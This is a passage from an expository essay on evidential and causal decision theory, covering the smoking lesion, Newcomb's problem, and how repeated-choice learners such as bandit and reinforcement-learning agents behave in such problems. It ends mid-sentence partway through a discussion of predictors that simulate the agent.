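When carriers enjoy smoking more, pooling makes the alternation very uneven but doesn't stop it. One round in which carriers follow their tastes adds so many smokers with the lesion that it takes more than 230 rounds of abstaining to dilute them. Carriers then smoke for a single round and the gap opens again. In the long run they decide to smoke in about one round in 234 and, counting slips, smoke 1.4 per cent of the time. Gradual adjustment leads to the same average but spreads the few smokers evenly over the rounds.

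| | Previous round only | All rounds pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental slips | Everyone abstains for one round, then smokes | Everyone abstains for 90 rounds, then smokes |
| Carriers slip more often | Everyone abstains permanently | Everyone abstains permanently |
| Carriers enjoy smoking more | Carriers smoke every second round | Carriers smoke about one round in 234 |

More data is normally better, but here the older data come from people who chose differently. To decide whether to include the opening round, a person has to judge whether people who smoked out of craving are evidence about people who decide by calculating V.

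### Whose behaviour counts as evidence

Some people who discuss the problem online think an evidential agent should count only people who reason as she does, and leave out those who smoked out of craving. They also think the usual story nearly contradicts itself. If all followers of EDT do what it recommends, they all do the same thing with or without the lesion, so the lesion can't be correlated with smoking among them.

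Opponents of EDT reply that this group contains no smokers, so it provides no evidence about what smoking would indicate. If the agent widens the group to include smokers, she must decide which of its correlations apply to her. She presumably wants to keep the one between the lesion and cancer and drop the one between the lesion and smoking, but EDT has no rule requiring this. Defenders of EDT answer that a decision theory doesn't have to supply its own probabilities.

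Restricting the evidence to people who reason as she does doesn't guarantee that the smoker returns to smoking. In the illustrations, everyone after the opening round knows the statistics and calculates V, but some people slip, so she can still find smokers among them. If the slips are accidental, she finds no gap and smokes, but if the lesion makes people more likely to slip, she finds a gap of 0.186 and abstains.

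She might object that the people who slipped had decided to abstain, while she is considering whether to decide to smoke. But then nobody in the data is like her, and she is again claiming that her choice is independent of the lesion. With the gap of 0.186 from slips, she would have to be about 73 per cent sure of that independence before she smoked.

Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses population data without asking how those data would change. In his version of the smoking problem, 75 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have a gene that raises the risk of cancer from 20 to 80 per cent. He calculates that under EDT the expected utility is −60 for smoking and −26 for not smoking, and concludes that an evidential agent mistakenly abstains. He then simulates populations in which agents with higher payoffs reproduce more, but leaves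 out EDT because of its "problems and unpopularity".

The agents in his simulations do adjust to changes in the population. In a prisoner's dilemma, each receives a signal about her opponent's type, and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. Agents who use the signal also consider how common each type has become. If there are three equally common types, an agent should be 90 per cent confident that her opponent is the type the signal indicates. If that type made up only 2 per cent of the population, she should be about 27 per cent confident. To reason the same way about smoking, agents would have to ask who still smokes once everyone follows EDT. If the remaining smokers had smoked by accident, they would be no more likely than anyone else to carry the gene, and Topper's evidential agents would smoke in the next round.

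In a mixed population, an evidential agent's choice can depend on whom she counts. Suppose the running example, in which carriers slip 3 per cent of the time and others 1 per cent, also includes some causal agents, who smoke regardless of the statistics. Because they smoke with or without the lesion, they bring the cancer rate among smokers closer to the average. Once they make up about 4 per cent of the population, the overall gap between smokers and abstainers drops below 0.05. An evidential agent who counts everyone then returns to smoking, while one who counts only her fellow evidential agents still finds a gap of 0.186 and abstains. In an evolutionary simulation like Topper's, the causal agents would probably reach 4 per cent, since each of them earns 5 units more per round than an abstainer.

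### Jumping off cliffs

One objection to counting only like-minded people is that it would also discard evidence that nobody should ignore. Suppose everyone who has ever jumped off a cliff was drunk. A sober follower of EDT could say that nobody who reasons as she does has ever jumped, so the deaths are no evidence of what would happen to her if she did.

The falling and smoking cases differ when people fall or smoke only by accident. If everyone became a sober follower of EDT, a few people would still lose their footing, and they would die as often as the drunk people who fell. The correlation between falling and death survives a change in how people decide, because the fall kills them. If people smoked only by accident, smoking would no longer be correlated with cancer, because that correlation depended on which people smoked.

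The same test works when the act causes part of the harm. Suppose smoking also added 10 percentage points to everyone's risk of cancer. The gap in the opening round would be 0.368 instead of 0.268. After a round of accidental slips, it would fall to 0.10 and stay there. This is still above the 0.05 threshold, so everyone would keep abstaining, and a causal agent would abstain too.

An evidential agent can therefore have a reason to treat cliffs and cigarettes differently without using causal notions, if she has seen what happens when people start to decide in a new way. Until then, she needs other evidence, such as what she knows about falling bodies. She also can't rely on the test if she doesn't know why people slip. When carriers slip more often, the gap stays at 0.186 from round to round. She would see the same constant gap if cigarettes raised everyone's risk of cancer by 18.6 percentage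 points and all slips were accidental.

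## One agent learning from its own past choices

If the smoker faces the same choice every morning, she can use her own record instead of statistics about other people, so she doesn't need to know how closely they resemble her. She can repeat whichever act has gone better for her so far.

### Repeating what has worked

The psychologist Edward Thorndike observed that animals tend to repeat what has brought them satisfaction, and called this the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that someone who follows this rule through a series of Newcomb-like problems comes to act as EDT recommends. He calls the proof trivial, and it can be reconstructed in a few lines.

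Suppose that every round has the same joint probabilities for the hidden state and the act, that the rounds are independent, and that she sees the utility u that follows. Her average for an act A is her total utility in the rounds where she did A, divided by the number of those rounds. Let 1(A) be 1 in those rounds and 0 in the others. By the law of large numbers, the average approaches

E[u · 1(A)] / P(A) = E[u | A] = V(A)

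So the act with the best average is the act with the highest V, and she can find it without any theory of what causes what.

The proof requires both acts to keep occurring, since otherwise one of the averages stops improving. It also assumes that the link between her acts and the hidden state stays the same even though she now uses the averages to choose her acts, which is often false.

The result also depends on where the rewards come from. Oesterheld (2019) examines agents rewarded by an overseer who calculates the expected utility of their actions. Both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's own can then shape the agent's behaviour. If an overseer scored the smoker by U, giving her −21 for each day she smoked and −26 for each day she abstained, she would learn to smoke even if illness usually followed her smoking days.

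### A lesion that lasts for life

Any cancer would come too late for her to learn from it, so suppose the lesion causes short bouts of illness instead. Each bout is a loss of 100 units. Carriers fall ill on 90 per cent of days and non-carriers on 10 per cent, whether or not they smoke. Carriers wake with a craving on 80 per cent of mornings and non-carriers on 20 per cent. The other figures are unchanged.

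A carrier then smokes on 74 per cent of days and a non-carrier on 26 per cent. Both have done 5 units better when they smoked than when they didn't, so anyone who chooses by her own record smokes.

| Record | Ill on smoking days | Ill on other days |
|---|---|---|
| One carrier | 90% | 90% |
| One non-carrier | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone's days together | 43.3% | 16.5% |

The gap in the bottom row comes from combining different people's records, because carriers contribute a large share of the smoking days. There is no such gap within one person's record if her lesion never changes, because the lesion can't be more common on her smoking days than on her other days, however much her behaviour varies. A gap would appear in her record only if something relevant changed over time, for example if the lesion grew and made both her cravings and her illness more frequent.

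This is consistent with Oesterheld's result, but it changes which V the agent's averages approach. Her rounds all share one lesion or the lack of one, so they are not independent draws from the population. Her averages therefore approach the V that an evidential agent would calculate after a perfect scan, even if she never sees a scan. Illness varies so much from day to day that she would need about 290 days of each kind before a difference of 5 units was twice its standard error.

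### When she can count only cigarettes

In the cancer case, she gets no feedback until it is too late, so her record consists only of her own acts. These are still evidence about the lesion. If she treats them as she would a stranger's, each day of smoking multiplies the odds that she has the lesion by 0.74 / 0.26, or 2.85, and each day of abstaining divides those odds by 2.85.

Suppose she has no earlier history, gets 5 units from each cigarette, and weighs only today's pleasure against today's news. She starts with a probability of 0.2.

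| Days abstained minus days smoked | P(lesion) | Cancer gap | Choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.268 | Abstain |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.136 | Abstain |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.056 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.021 | Smoke |

After three days of abstaining, she is so confident of being healthy that one cigarette can't worry her much. She smokes on the fourth day, which takes her back to the third row. She then abstains on the fifth day, smokes on the sixth, and keeps alternating as long as she chooses this way.

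The alternation depends on a questionable reading of her record. She abstained because of a calculation, whereas most abstainers in the population had no craving. If she discounts her earlier abstentions for this reason, she should discount today's too, and then she has no reason not to smoke. A smoker who had acted on her cravings for a month probably wouldn't alternate either. By then she would usually be nearly certain whether she had the lesion, and would smoke every day.

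### A condition that comes and goes

Suppose instead that each night there is a fresh 20 per cent chance that the hidden condition will be present the next day, when it affects craving and illness at the same rates as the lesion. Her own record now shows the full gap of 0.268, so repeating what has worked leads her to abstain.

Whether she goes on abstaining depends on why she still smokes now and then. If she tosses a coin on some mornings to keep her record up to date, the coin is as likely to make her smoke on a good day as on a bad one. On those mornings, smoking averages −21 and abstaining −26, so she learns to smoke once these results outweigh her older data. But if she smokes only when a craving overcomes her, half of her smoking days bring illness, and abstaining keeps the better average in her record.

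She could avoid the problem by writing down each morning whether she has a craving and keeping separate averages for mornings with and without one. Smoking is then better by 5 in both cases, as the tickle defence predicts.

### The casino

A gambler can gain much more than 5 units by keeping this kind of record. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. (A "bandit" is a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payouts.) Half the customers are drunk, and the machines blink half the time. Sober customers prefer M1 when the machines aren't blinking and M2 when they are, and drunk customers prefer the reverse.

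The casino has learned these habits and sets the chance of winning accordingly. An asterisk in the table marks the machine a customer in each situation would naturally choose.

| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent. Inspectors check this by sending random customers to random machines. In this test, M1 pays out at a rate of (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30, and so does M2, so the casino passes. But customers who choose for themselves always get a payout rate marked with an asterisk. Half of those who play M1 win with probability 0.10 and half with probability 0.20, for an average of 0.15. The average for M2 is the same.

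Neither figure tells a gambler which machine to play, since the machines tie in both. She can't see how the casino's scheme works, but she can notice which machine she is about to choose. Let w be her chance of winning on M1 when she was inclined towards M2. Random assignment puts equal numbers of M1-inclined and M2-inclined customers on M1, so

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × w

and w = 0.45. By going against her first inclination every time, she triples her chance of winning.

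Bareinboim and his co-authors call this rule the regret decision criterion. When she is inclined to choose x, she picks the act a that would pay best for someone with that inclination. She can learn how well following an inclination pays from data on people who followed theirs. To learn how well defying it pays, she can stop just before acting, record her inclination, and then randomize. If there are only two machines and she already has both observational and experimental data, she can use the equation above instead.

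In the simulations, each learner played 1,000 rounds, and results were averaged over 1,000 repetitions. Regret was the expected winnings lost compared with a player who always knows the best machine. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each machine with the probability that it is the better one, had a regret of about 150, equivalent to winning 30 per cent of the rounds instead of 45 per cent. When the method also took account of the player's inclination, regret fell to 11. A version that started with the observed payouts and favoured the machine that looked better reduced it to about 1.

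The authors' other casino makes the two kinds of data disagree.

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who choose for themselves | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Customers assigned at random | 0.35 | 0.375 |

A gambler who uses the first row as her V plays M1, and one who uses the second row as her U plays M2. Both do better if they notice which one they are inclined to play. A gambler inclined towards M1 wins 40 per cent of the time if she plays it and 60 per cent if she switches. A gambler inclined towards M2 wins 15 per cent of the time if she plays it and 30 per cent if she switches. Once she knows her inclination, switching has both the higher V and the higher U, and by switching she wins 45 per cent of the time overall.

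### First inclinations and tickles

A first inclination works like a tickle. It doesn't tell the gambler whether she is drunk, but once she knows it, her final choice gives her no further evidence about the hidden state. The same calculation works for the original smoker. If everyone had to smoke, 26 per cent would get cancer. The 35.6 per cent who would have smoked anyway have a cancer rate of 43.3 per cent, so the rate r among the rest satisfies

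0.26 = 0.356 × 0.433 + 0.644 × r

which gives r = 0.165, the rate they have when they abstain. A person inclined to smoke therefore has a 43.3 per cent chance of cancer whichever act she finally chooses, and a person inclined to abstain has a 16.5 per cent chance. Both do better by smoking.

In the casino, unlike in the smoker's case, a causal agent also benefits from noticing her inclination, because which machine is better depends on the hidden state.

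An inclination can also be useful to someone who doesn't know how the hidden cause works. The smoker had to know that the lesion acts through cravings, but the gambler only has to notice what she is inclined to choose, since that inclination already reflects whatever is influencing her.

But the rule works only if the hidden state does not influence her again between the inclination and the act. If drunk customers found it harder to change their minds, switching would be a sign of sobriety, and some of the correlation would return. Her inclinations must also be genuine. A gambler who knows she will do the opposite of whatever she first wants may stop wanting anything in particular, or may start to anticipate the switch.

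### Newcomb's problem, round after round

One-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem, but whether an agent who plays it repeatedly learns to take one box depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose the predictor knows how likely she is to take one box but can't foresee the random draw that settles her choice in a given round. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied this version in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. They call the probabilities with which an agent chooses her acts her policy.

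In their example, the transparent box holds 5 units, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. One-boxing then yields 10x on average, and two-boxing yields 10x + 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average for one box | Average for both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
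| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

Taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one at every probability. A learner who keeps her estimates up to date therefore takes both boxes more and more often, which lowers her income. She never sees this cause when she compares the two acts, because their average payoffs fall together.

Bell and colleagues give driverless cars as a practical case. A manufacturer might test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, without other drivers knowing which kind of day it is, and find that careful driving is better. But once every car of that type drives carefully and other drivers know it, they may start cutting in, which the test could not have revealed.

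Suppose the predictor foresees each act, including the result of any coin toss, and is right with probability r. One-boxing averages 10r and two-boxing averages 5 + 10(1 − r), so one-boxing wins whenever r is above 0.75. At 0.95 the averages are 9.5 and 5.5, and the learner takes one box. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary learning problem, in which rewards depend only on the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learning programs facing a version of Newcomb's problem learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

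A learner who experiments by tossing coins can therefore come to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The coin breaks the link between her choice and the lesion, but not the link between her choice and the prediction of someone who foresees how the coin will land. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same two choices for a different reason.

### Where learning can settle

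Bell and colleagues prove general results about learners who estimate the reward of each act and come to choose the acts with the best estimates. Their main theorem is that if such a learner's policy settles, and her estimates become accurate when it does, the policy must be strongly ratifiable. This means that every act she still takes has the highest expected reward, given that she follows that policy. Otherwise she would eventually estimate that another act was better, and her policy would change.

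When the predictor foresees only the agent's policy, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy, although always taking one box pays twice as much. She can settle on taking one box only if she stops experimenting before she discovers what taking both would pay.

The smoker who experiments by tossing coins has an easier problem, because her hidden condition does not depend on her policy. Smoking is 5 units better under any policy, so by the theorem she can settle only on smoking.

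The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle. If the rewards change continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, where Death foresees the traveller's policy, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner who always goes to the city that looks better, apart from increasingly rare experiments, never mixes evenly and so never settles. The paper also gives a problem with three acts in which learners who mix more smoothly almost surely fail to settle.

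Other theorems concern how often a learner takes each act in the long run when her policy approaches certainty of one act at any given time, but which act it favours may keep changing. If she keeps taking two acts a positive share of the time, both must yield the same reward when each is her settled habit. The paper conjectures that in some problems even these shares never settle. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied the learner's probabilities, with losses counting ten times as much as wins, the learner kept switching between favourites, and each phase lasted longer than the last.

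In Newcomb's problem, a learner may also never settle on one choice. Suppose she experiments in 5 per cent of rounds and weights all her past rounds equally. While she mostly takes one box, her occasional two-boxing pays 14.5 on average, so it soon looks better and she switches to it. The predictor foresees the switch, so two-boxing now pays only 5.5, and its average falls until she switches back. She can continue like this indefinitely, taking both boxes in only about 11 per cent of rounds. But if she starts out mostly taking both boxes, her experiments with one box pay about 0.5, so she never switches.

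Learners facing a predictor who foresees policies do better if they compare policies instead of acts. Suppose a learner takes one box throughout one month and both boxes throughout the next. She averages 10 units per round in the first month and 5 in the second, so she adopts one-boxing. This fits Oesterheld's result, since she still does what has worked well but now judges policies instead of acts.

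Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learner that evaluates policies more cautiously. It can consider several hypotheses about the world without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. They report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem and does better than agents based on the classical decision theories. Their program is a proof of concept for problems in which a single situation repeats. The caution probably does not explain why the learner takes one box, because comparing the two fixed policies is enough to favour one box.

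### When today's choice affects tomorrow's prediction

A causal agent can also take one box, if doing so helps to fill later boxes, as in the example of Wednesday's choice and Thursday's box. Suppose the predictor simply expects her to repeat yesterday's act. If she values tomorrow's money at δ times today's, then

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1,000,000δ − 1,000

and she takes one box whenever δ is above 0.001. In the last round there is no tomorrow, so she takes both. She still takes one box in the round before it, because this predictor goes by what she did and doesn't care about her plans.

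A predictor with a longer memory gives her the same kind of reason. Suppose it fills the box with a probability equal to the share of her last 100 choices in which she took one box. Each time she takes one box instead of both, she raises that probability by 0.01 in each of the next 100 rounds. Together, these increases are worth $1,000,000 if she doesn't discount the future. Even if only one round remains after this one, the expected gain is $10,000.

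She has no such reason if the predictor scans her brain afresh each morning before she chooses. Today's choice then doesn't affect what is in tomorrow's box, however accurate the predictor has been, so she takes both boxes.

A learner who counts only each day's winnings may miss the causal benefit of one-boxing, which is that it fills the next day's opaque box. Suppose again that the predictor copies yesterday's act. If she chooses each day's act independently, with a fixed probability, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act she chooses, and two-boxing averages $1,000 more. But if she repeats yesterday's act 95 per cent of the time, the box is full on 95 per cent of her one-box days and 5 per cent of her two-box days. One-boxing then averages $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, the same as with a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time. She learns to take one box because her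 successive choices are correlated, without noticing that each choice affects the next day's box.

### The next act or the whole policy

When a farsighted agent plans several acts, EDT has to specify which of them count as evidence, a question that doesn't arise in a single round. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, distinguish two versions of EDT. In one, the agent predicts what she will observe next by treating only her past acts and the act she is about to take as evidence. In the other, she also treats everything she plans to do later as evidence.

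CDT has only one version, because imagining an intervention on a future act gives the agent no evidence about the present. Her past acts are still evidence, so a smoker who follows CDT and has smoked most mornings may conclude that she probably has the lesion. But she doesn't think today's cigarette makes it any more likely.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people want to pet kittens. Half of all people have it. Having a doctor cure it lowers the payoff by 4 units, and leaving it untreated lowers the payoff by 10. An infected person who skips the doctor falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten, while a healthy person who skips the doctor always meets one. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting adds only 1 unit, so an evidential agent plans not to pet.

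If she counts only her next act as evidence, she assigns a probability of 0.4 to falling ill immediately. Skipping the doctor is then worth −4.3, so she sees the doctor, which is worth −4. If she counts her whole plan, her intention not to pet a kitten she hasn't yet met is some evidence that she is healthy. The probability of falling ill immediately drops to 10/31, skipping the doctor is worth −3.5, and she stays at home.

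But the example depends on an odd detail. Everitt and his co-authors give people who have already fallen ill a second choice that has no consequences, and assume half of them choose "no". An agent who plans always to choose "no" therefore matches only half of the people who fall ill at once, which makes immediate illness look less likely. Without this second choice, the chance of immediate illness given her plan is 20/41 and skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1, so she goes to the doctor under both versions. Most infected people never meet a kitten, so they are consistent with a plan to refuse one even though they never had the chance to.

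Another of their examples shows the difference more clearly. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent is allowed to look inside the opaque box before choosing. She could plan to look and then take one box whatever she sees. If only her next act counts as evidence, looking is no evidence about the contents, and the plan is worth $500,000. If the whole plan counts, adopting it is evidence that the box is full, and the plan is worth $990,000. But she can't rely on herself to carry it out, because once she has seen the contents she will prefer to take both boxes. Under either version, she does best not to look.

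Looking ahead also changes what the smoker does if she counts her own cigarettes as evidence. Cancer appears only after all her choices, when every cigarette is in the past, so both versions of EDT lead to the same choices. Evidence from her record that she has the lesion can lower her expected utility by at most 80 units, the difference between a carrier's expected loss from cancer and a non-carrier's, while each cigarette adds 5. With ten days to plan, she smokes on four of them, as often as the smoker who looked only at today. With 29 days or more, she smokes every day, even though she expects to conclude from her record that she has the lesion.

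## Mechanisms under which the correlation persists

An evidential agent can return to smoking once she can observe whatever links her choice to the lesion, but sometimes she can't. The lesion might act on her reasoning itself, or she might not know what she values. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have information about her that she lacks, or may simulate her thinking.

### A lesion that changes how people reason

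The tickle defence assumes that the lesion makes a rational person smoke only through her beliefs and desires. But the lesion might instead make her more likely to accept CDT, and so to smoke because CDT recommends it. Eells argued that this couldn't happen to a rational person, because her beliefs and desires already settle which act is rational. Ahmed called the idea absurd for a different reason, which is that a realistic lesion would also lead people who had never heard of the correlation to smoke. EDT and CDT recommend the same act to those people, so the lesion can't be influencing them through their choice of theory.

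Neal answers both arguments. Eells's argument works only if everybody has correctly settled which decision theory is right, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about this for decades. Ahmed's argument works only if some people are unaware of the correlation, so Neal describes a case in which everyone believes that smoking and cancer are correlated although neither causes the other. Everyone also likes smoking equally. The belief is false at first, but some people smoke and others abstain because of it. Researchers later find that the correlation is real. A randomized trial shows that cigarettes are harmless, and when the researchers interview smokers and abstainers, they find no difference in beliefs or desires. The remaining explanation is that something makes people more likely both to get cancer and to use a decision rule that recommends smoking.

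In the running example, suppose nobody has cravings, but 74 per cent of carriers and 26 per cent of non-carriers decide to smoke after reasoning about it. The cancer gap is again 0.268. An agent who doesn't know what she will conclude has no earlier sign of whether she is a carrier, so she abstains under EDT and smokes under CDT.

A follower of EDT presumably knows that she follows EDT. Suppose she is certain that she reasons like the abstainers and would smoke only by accident. Smoking would then be no evidence of the lesion. Her probability of cancer would be 0.165 either way, and V would be −11.5 for smoking and −16.5 for abstaining, so she should smoke according to EDT. If she were certain that she reasons like the smokers, smoking would again be better by 5. She abstains only if she is uncertain about her own reasoning, though a little uncertainty is enough. If people accidentally act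 against their reasoning 1 per cent of the time, she has to be about 99.8 per cent sure that she reasons like the abstainers before the difference in cancer probability between smoking and abstaining falls below 0.05 and smoking becomes the better choice.

Ahmed himself describes this kind of uncertainty in discussing the prisoner's dilemma. In Neal's version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. Each can secretly replace that payment with $1,000 to herself, which leaves her $1,000 better off whatever the other does. Suppose they share a way of deliberating that is partly a matter of chance. Alice may know her beliefs, desires and current inclination, but Ahmed points out that she also needs to know which choice they will lead to, and she can find that out only by choosing. Until then, her choice is evidence about Sue's.

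EDT recommends that Alice leave her payment alone even if her choice is only very weakly correlated with Sue's. The probability that Sue leaves hers only has to be more than 0.001 higher if Alice leaves hers than if she doesn't. Neal calculates that this condition holds as long as Alice's knowledge of people like them is equivalent to having seen fewer than about 1,000 cases, evenly split between the two choices.

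Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts a shared way of deliberating but rejects a lesion that affects decision rules. Ahmed's positions are compatible, because his objection to the lesion concerned people who had never heard of the correlation. But that objection doesn't apply to Neal's story, which is contrived but possible, and evidential and causal decision theory disagree in that case.

Neal thinks the agent should smoke even then. If you noticed that good reasoners get cancer more often than bad ones, perhaps because one gene affects both reasoning and cancer risk, you wouldn't expect to protect yourself by reasoning badly. This comparison is persuasive if smoking is already the rational choice. But a follower of EDT thinks abstaining is rational, so she won't accept that the comparison describes her.

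### Robots that don't know what they value

The tickle defence also requires the agent to know her desires. A thought experiment from online discussions of decision theory describes a population of robots that don't know theirs. Half are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10 units, and the other half value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100.

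| | Smoke-lover | Other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | −1 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Each robot knows all this except which kind it is. It has a component that calculates expected utilities from its values, but the component that stores its beliefs can't access those values or observe the calculation. The robot can therefore learn its values only from its own actions.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns probability 0.5 to being destroyed, whether or not it smokes. Its U is −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so it smokes. A smoke-lover that follows EDT smokes only if smoking raises its probability of destruction by less than 0.10. If every smoke-lover smoked, smoking would be strong evidence of being one, so they would stop. If they smoked only by accident, smoking would be no evidence, so they would start. The population can therefore settle only where smoking raises the probability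 by exactly 0.10. If every robot smokes by accident 1 per cent of the time, smoke-lovers at this equilibrium smoke about 1.5 per cent of the time in total. The hunter still destroys the smoke-lovers, though nearly all of them have given up a pleasure worth 10 units.

The example's inventor concedes that this is a bad way to design a robot, but thinks people can be similarly ignorant of their own values.

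One critic replied that such ignorance can count against CDT too. Suppose the robots don't mind being destroyed, and smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units but later causes an illness that costs 100. The hunter destroys the smoke-lovers before they fall ill, so smoking is good for them. But a smoke-lover that follows CDT doesn't know that it is one. By its own values, smoking is worth 10 if it is a smoke-lover and −90 if it isn't. At even odds that averages −40, so it abstains. It would smoke only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of being a smoke-lover. Under EDT, it can reason that the other robots never have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover.

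A defender of CDT compared this to a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. If you think most people are evil and have no idea which kind you are, you should leave the sword alone. A warm feeling at the thought of using it well would be extra evidence about which kind you are, and the robots can't have such evidence.

EDT's advantage in the critic's example also depends on what the other robots do, because either smoking or abstaining can persist among smoke-lovers once it is the norm. With 1 per cent random smoking, if all the other smoke-lovers smoke, a robot that smokes is 99 per cent likely to be a smoke-lover. V(smoke) is then 9, so an evidential robot smokes too. If the others smoke only at random, the probability is 50 per cent and V(smoke) is −40, so an evidential robot abstains.

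The critic suspected that the real fault lies in the calculation. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but still uses a smoke-lover's values to evaluate that possibility. If it used the other robots' values there, both kinds of robot would do the same calculation and make the same choice. Their acts would then carry no information about what they value, and the problem would disappear.

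The inventor later proposed a stronger form of the tickle defence, in which an agent knows in advance how likely she is to choose each act, apart from occasional random experiments. In the original example, a robot that knows it will smoke 99 per cent of the time can infer that it is a smoke-lover. It learns nothing more from whether it then smokes, so EDT recommends smoking. By the same reasoning, an evidential agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee her random experiments.

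Two kinds of correlation survive even this much self-knowledge. A predictor might foresee the random experiments too, or the lesion might act after the decision by making her hand slip. In the second case, carriers slip more often, which also kept the population abstaining round after round.

### A predictor who knows more than the agent

In Newcomb's problem, the agent plainly wants money. The correlation persists if the predictor uses facts about her that she doesn't know or whose significance she doesn't understand. Neal's condition, that nothing she knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, depends on this ignorance.

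Neal shows how easily a story can break this condition. Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) imagine a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra predicts contestants' choices with 99 per cent accuracy. Cassandra asks one contestant, a graduate student in philosophy, only whether she is one. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that, although the story makes fun of her, she could have worked out beforehand that the box was empty, because she knew that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. Leaving the $1,000 behind would have gained her nothing, so an evidential agent with the same knowledge would also have taken both.

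Now suppose she has just started the course and doesn't know what other philosophy students choose. If she thinks she is typical of them, her choice is evidence of what they usually choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. EDT then recommends taking one box. If she used to be a military intelligence officer and thinks this makes her unusual, she may learn little about herself from Cassandra's record with other students.

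Neal shows with a numerical example how a predictor could work from such categories without fantastic powers. The predictor divides people into two groups and knows how often each group takes one box. To be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, it sometimes has to predict at random.

| | Share of people | Take one box | Chance that the opaque box is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
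| Smaller group | 20% | 55% | 100% |

The predictor is right about 77 per cent of the time. An agent who knows this table but not her own group should expect the million with probability 0.77 if she takes one box and 0.23 if she takes both. V is about $770,000 for one box and $231,000 for both, so EDT recommends one box. CDT recommends both, as usual. An agent could plausibly not know her group if it depends on something like brain volume or a gene.

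Once she learns which group she belongs to, evidential and causal decision theory no longer differ, and she takes both boxes under either. Her chance of the million is 13.9 per cent in the larger group and 100 per cent in the smaller one, whatever she takes.

She may also know her group but not how its members tend to choose. Neal calculates how accurate she should then expect a predictor who is right 70 per cent of the time overall to be in her own case. If there are two groups of equal size and she has no reason to expect them to differ, the figure is still exactly 70 per cent. If her group is only a fifth of the population, it is about 63 per cent. In Neal's most lopsided example, she should give the predictor a 76.9 per cent chance of being right if she takes one box but only 28.7 per cent if she takes both.

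That example violates Neal's condition badly, but EDT and CDT still disagree about it, so the condition is stricter than their disagreement requires. The probability of the million is 0.769 if she takes one box and 1 − 0.287 = 0.713 if she takes both. The difference is 0.056, and EDT recommends one box whenever the difference exceeds 0.001.

Her knowledge of her own deliberation could close even a gap of that size. For example, if she thinks the predictor goes by her first inclination, she can notice that inclination and then take both boxes. In one experiment, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 participants that a program had analysed their earlier choices and was usually right about whether people would take one box or two. Of these participants, 65 per cent took one box. Ahmed suggested that they may have thought the program detected their inclinations, in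 which case EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think the participants believed this.

Deciding at random can have the same effect. Suppose half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the rest do so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell which group each belongs to but can't foresee the random draw. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant who has settled on taking one box with probability 0.8 knows that it predicted one box, so she learns nothing about the money from the outcome of the draw.

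### A predictor who simulates the agent

Neal doubts that categories could give near-perfect accuracy. Someone's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or her pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 9,999 times in 10,000, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail. Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, on the view that consciousness depends on how a mind works, not what it is made of. An agent who knows that the predictor works this way can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

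This changes what her choice might cause. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and wants the real participant to have the money. Then

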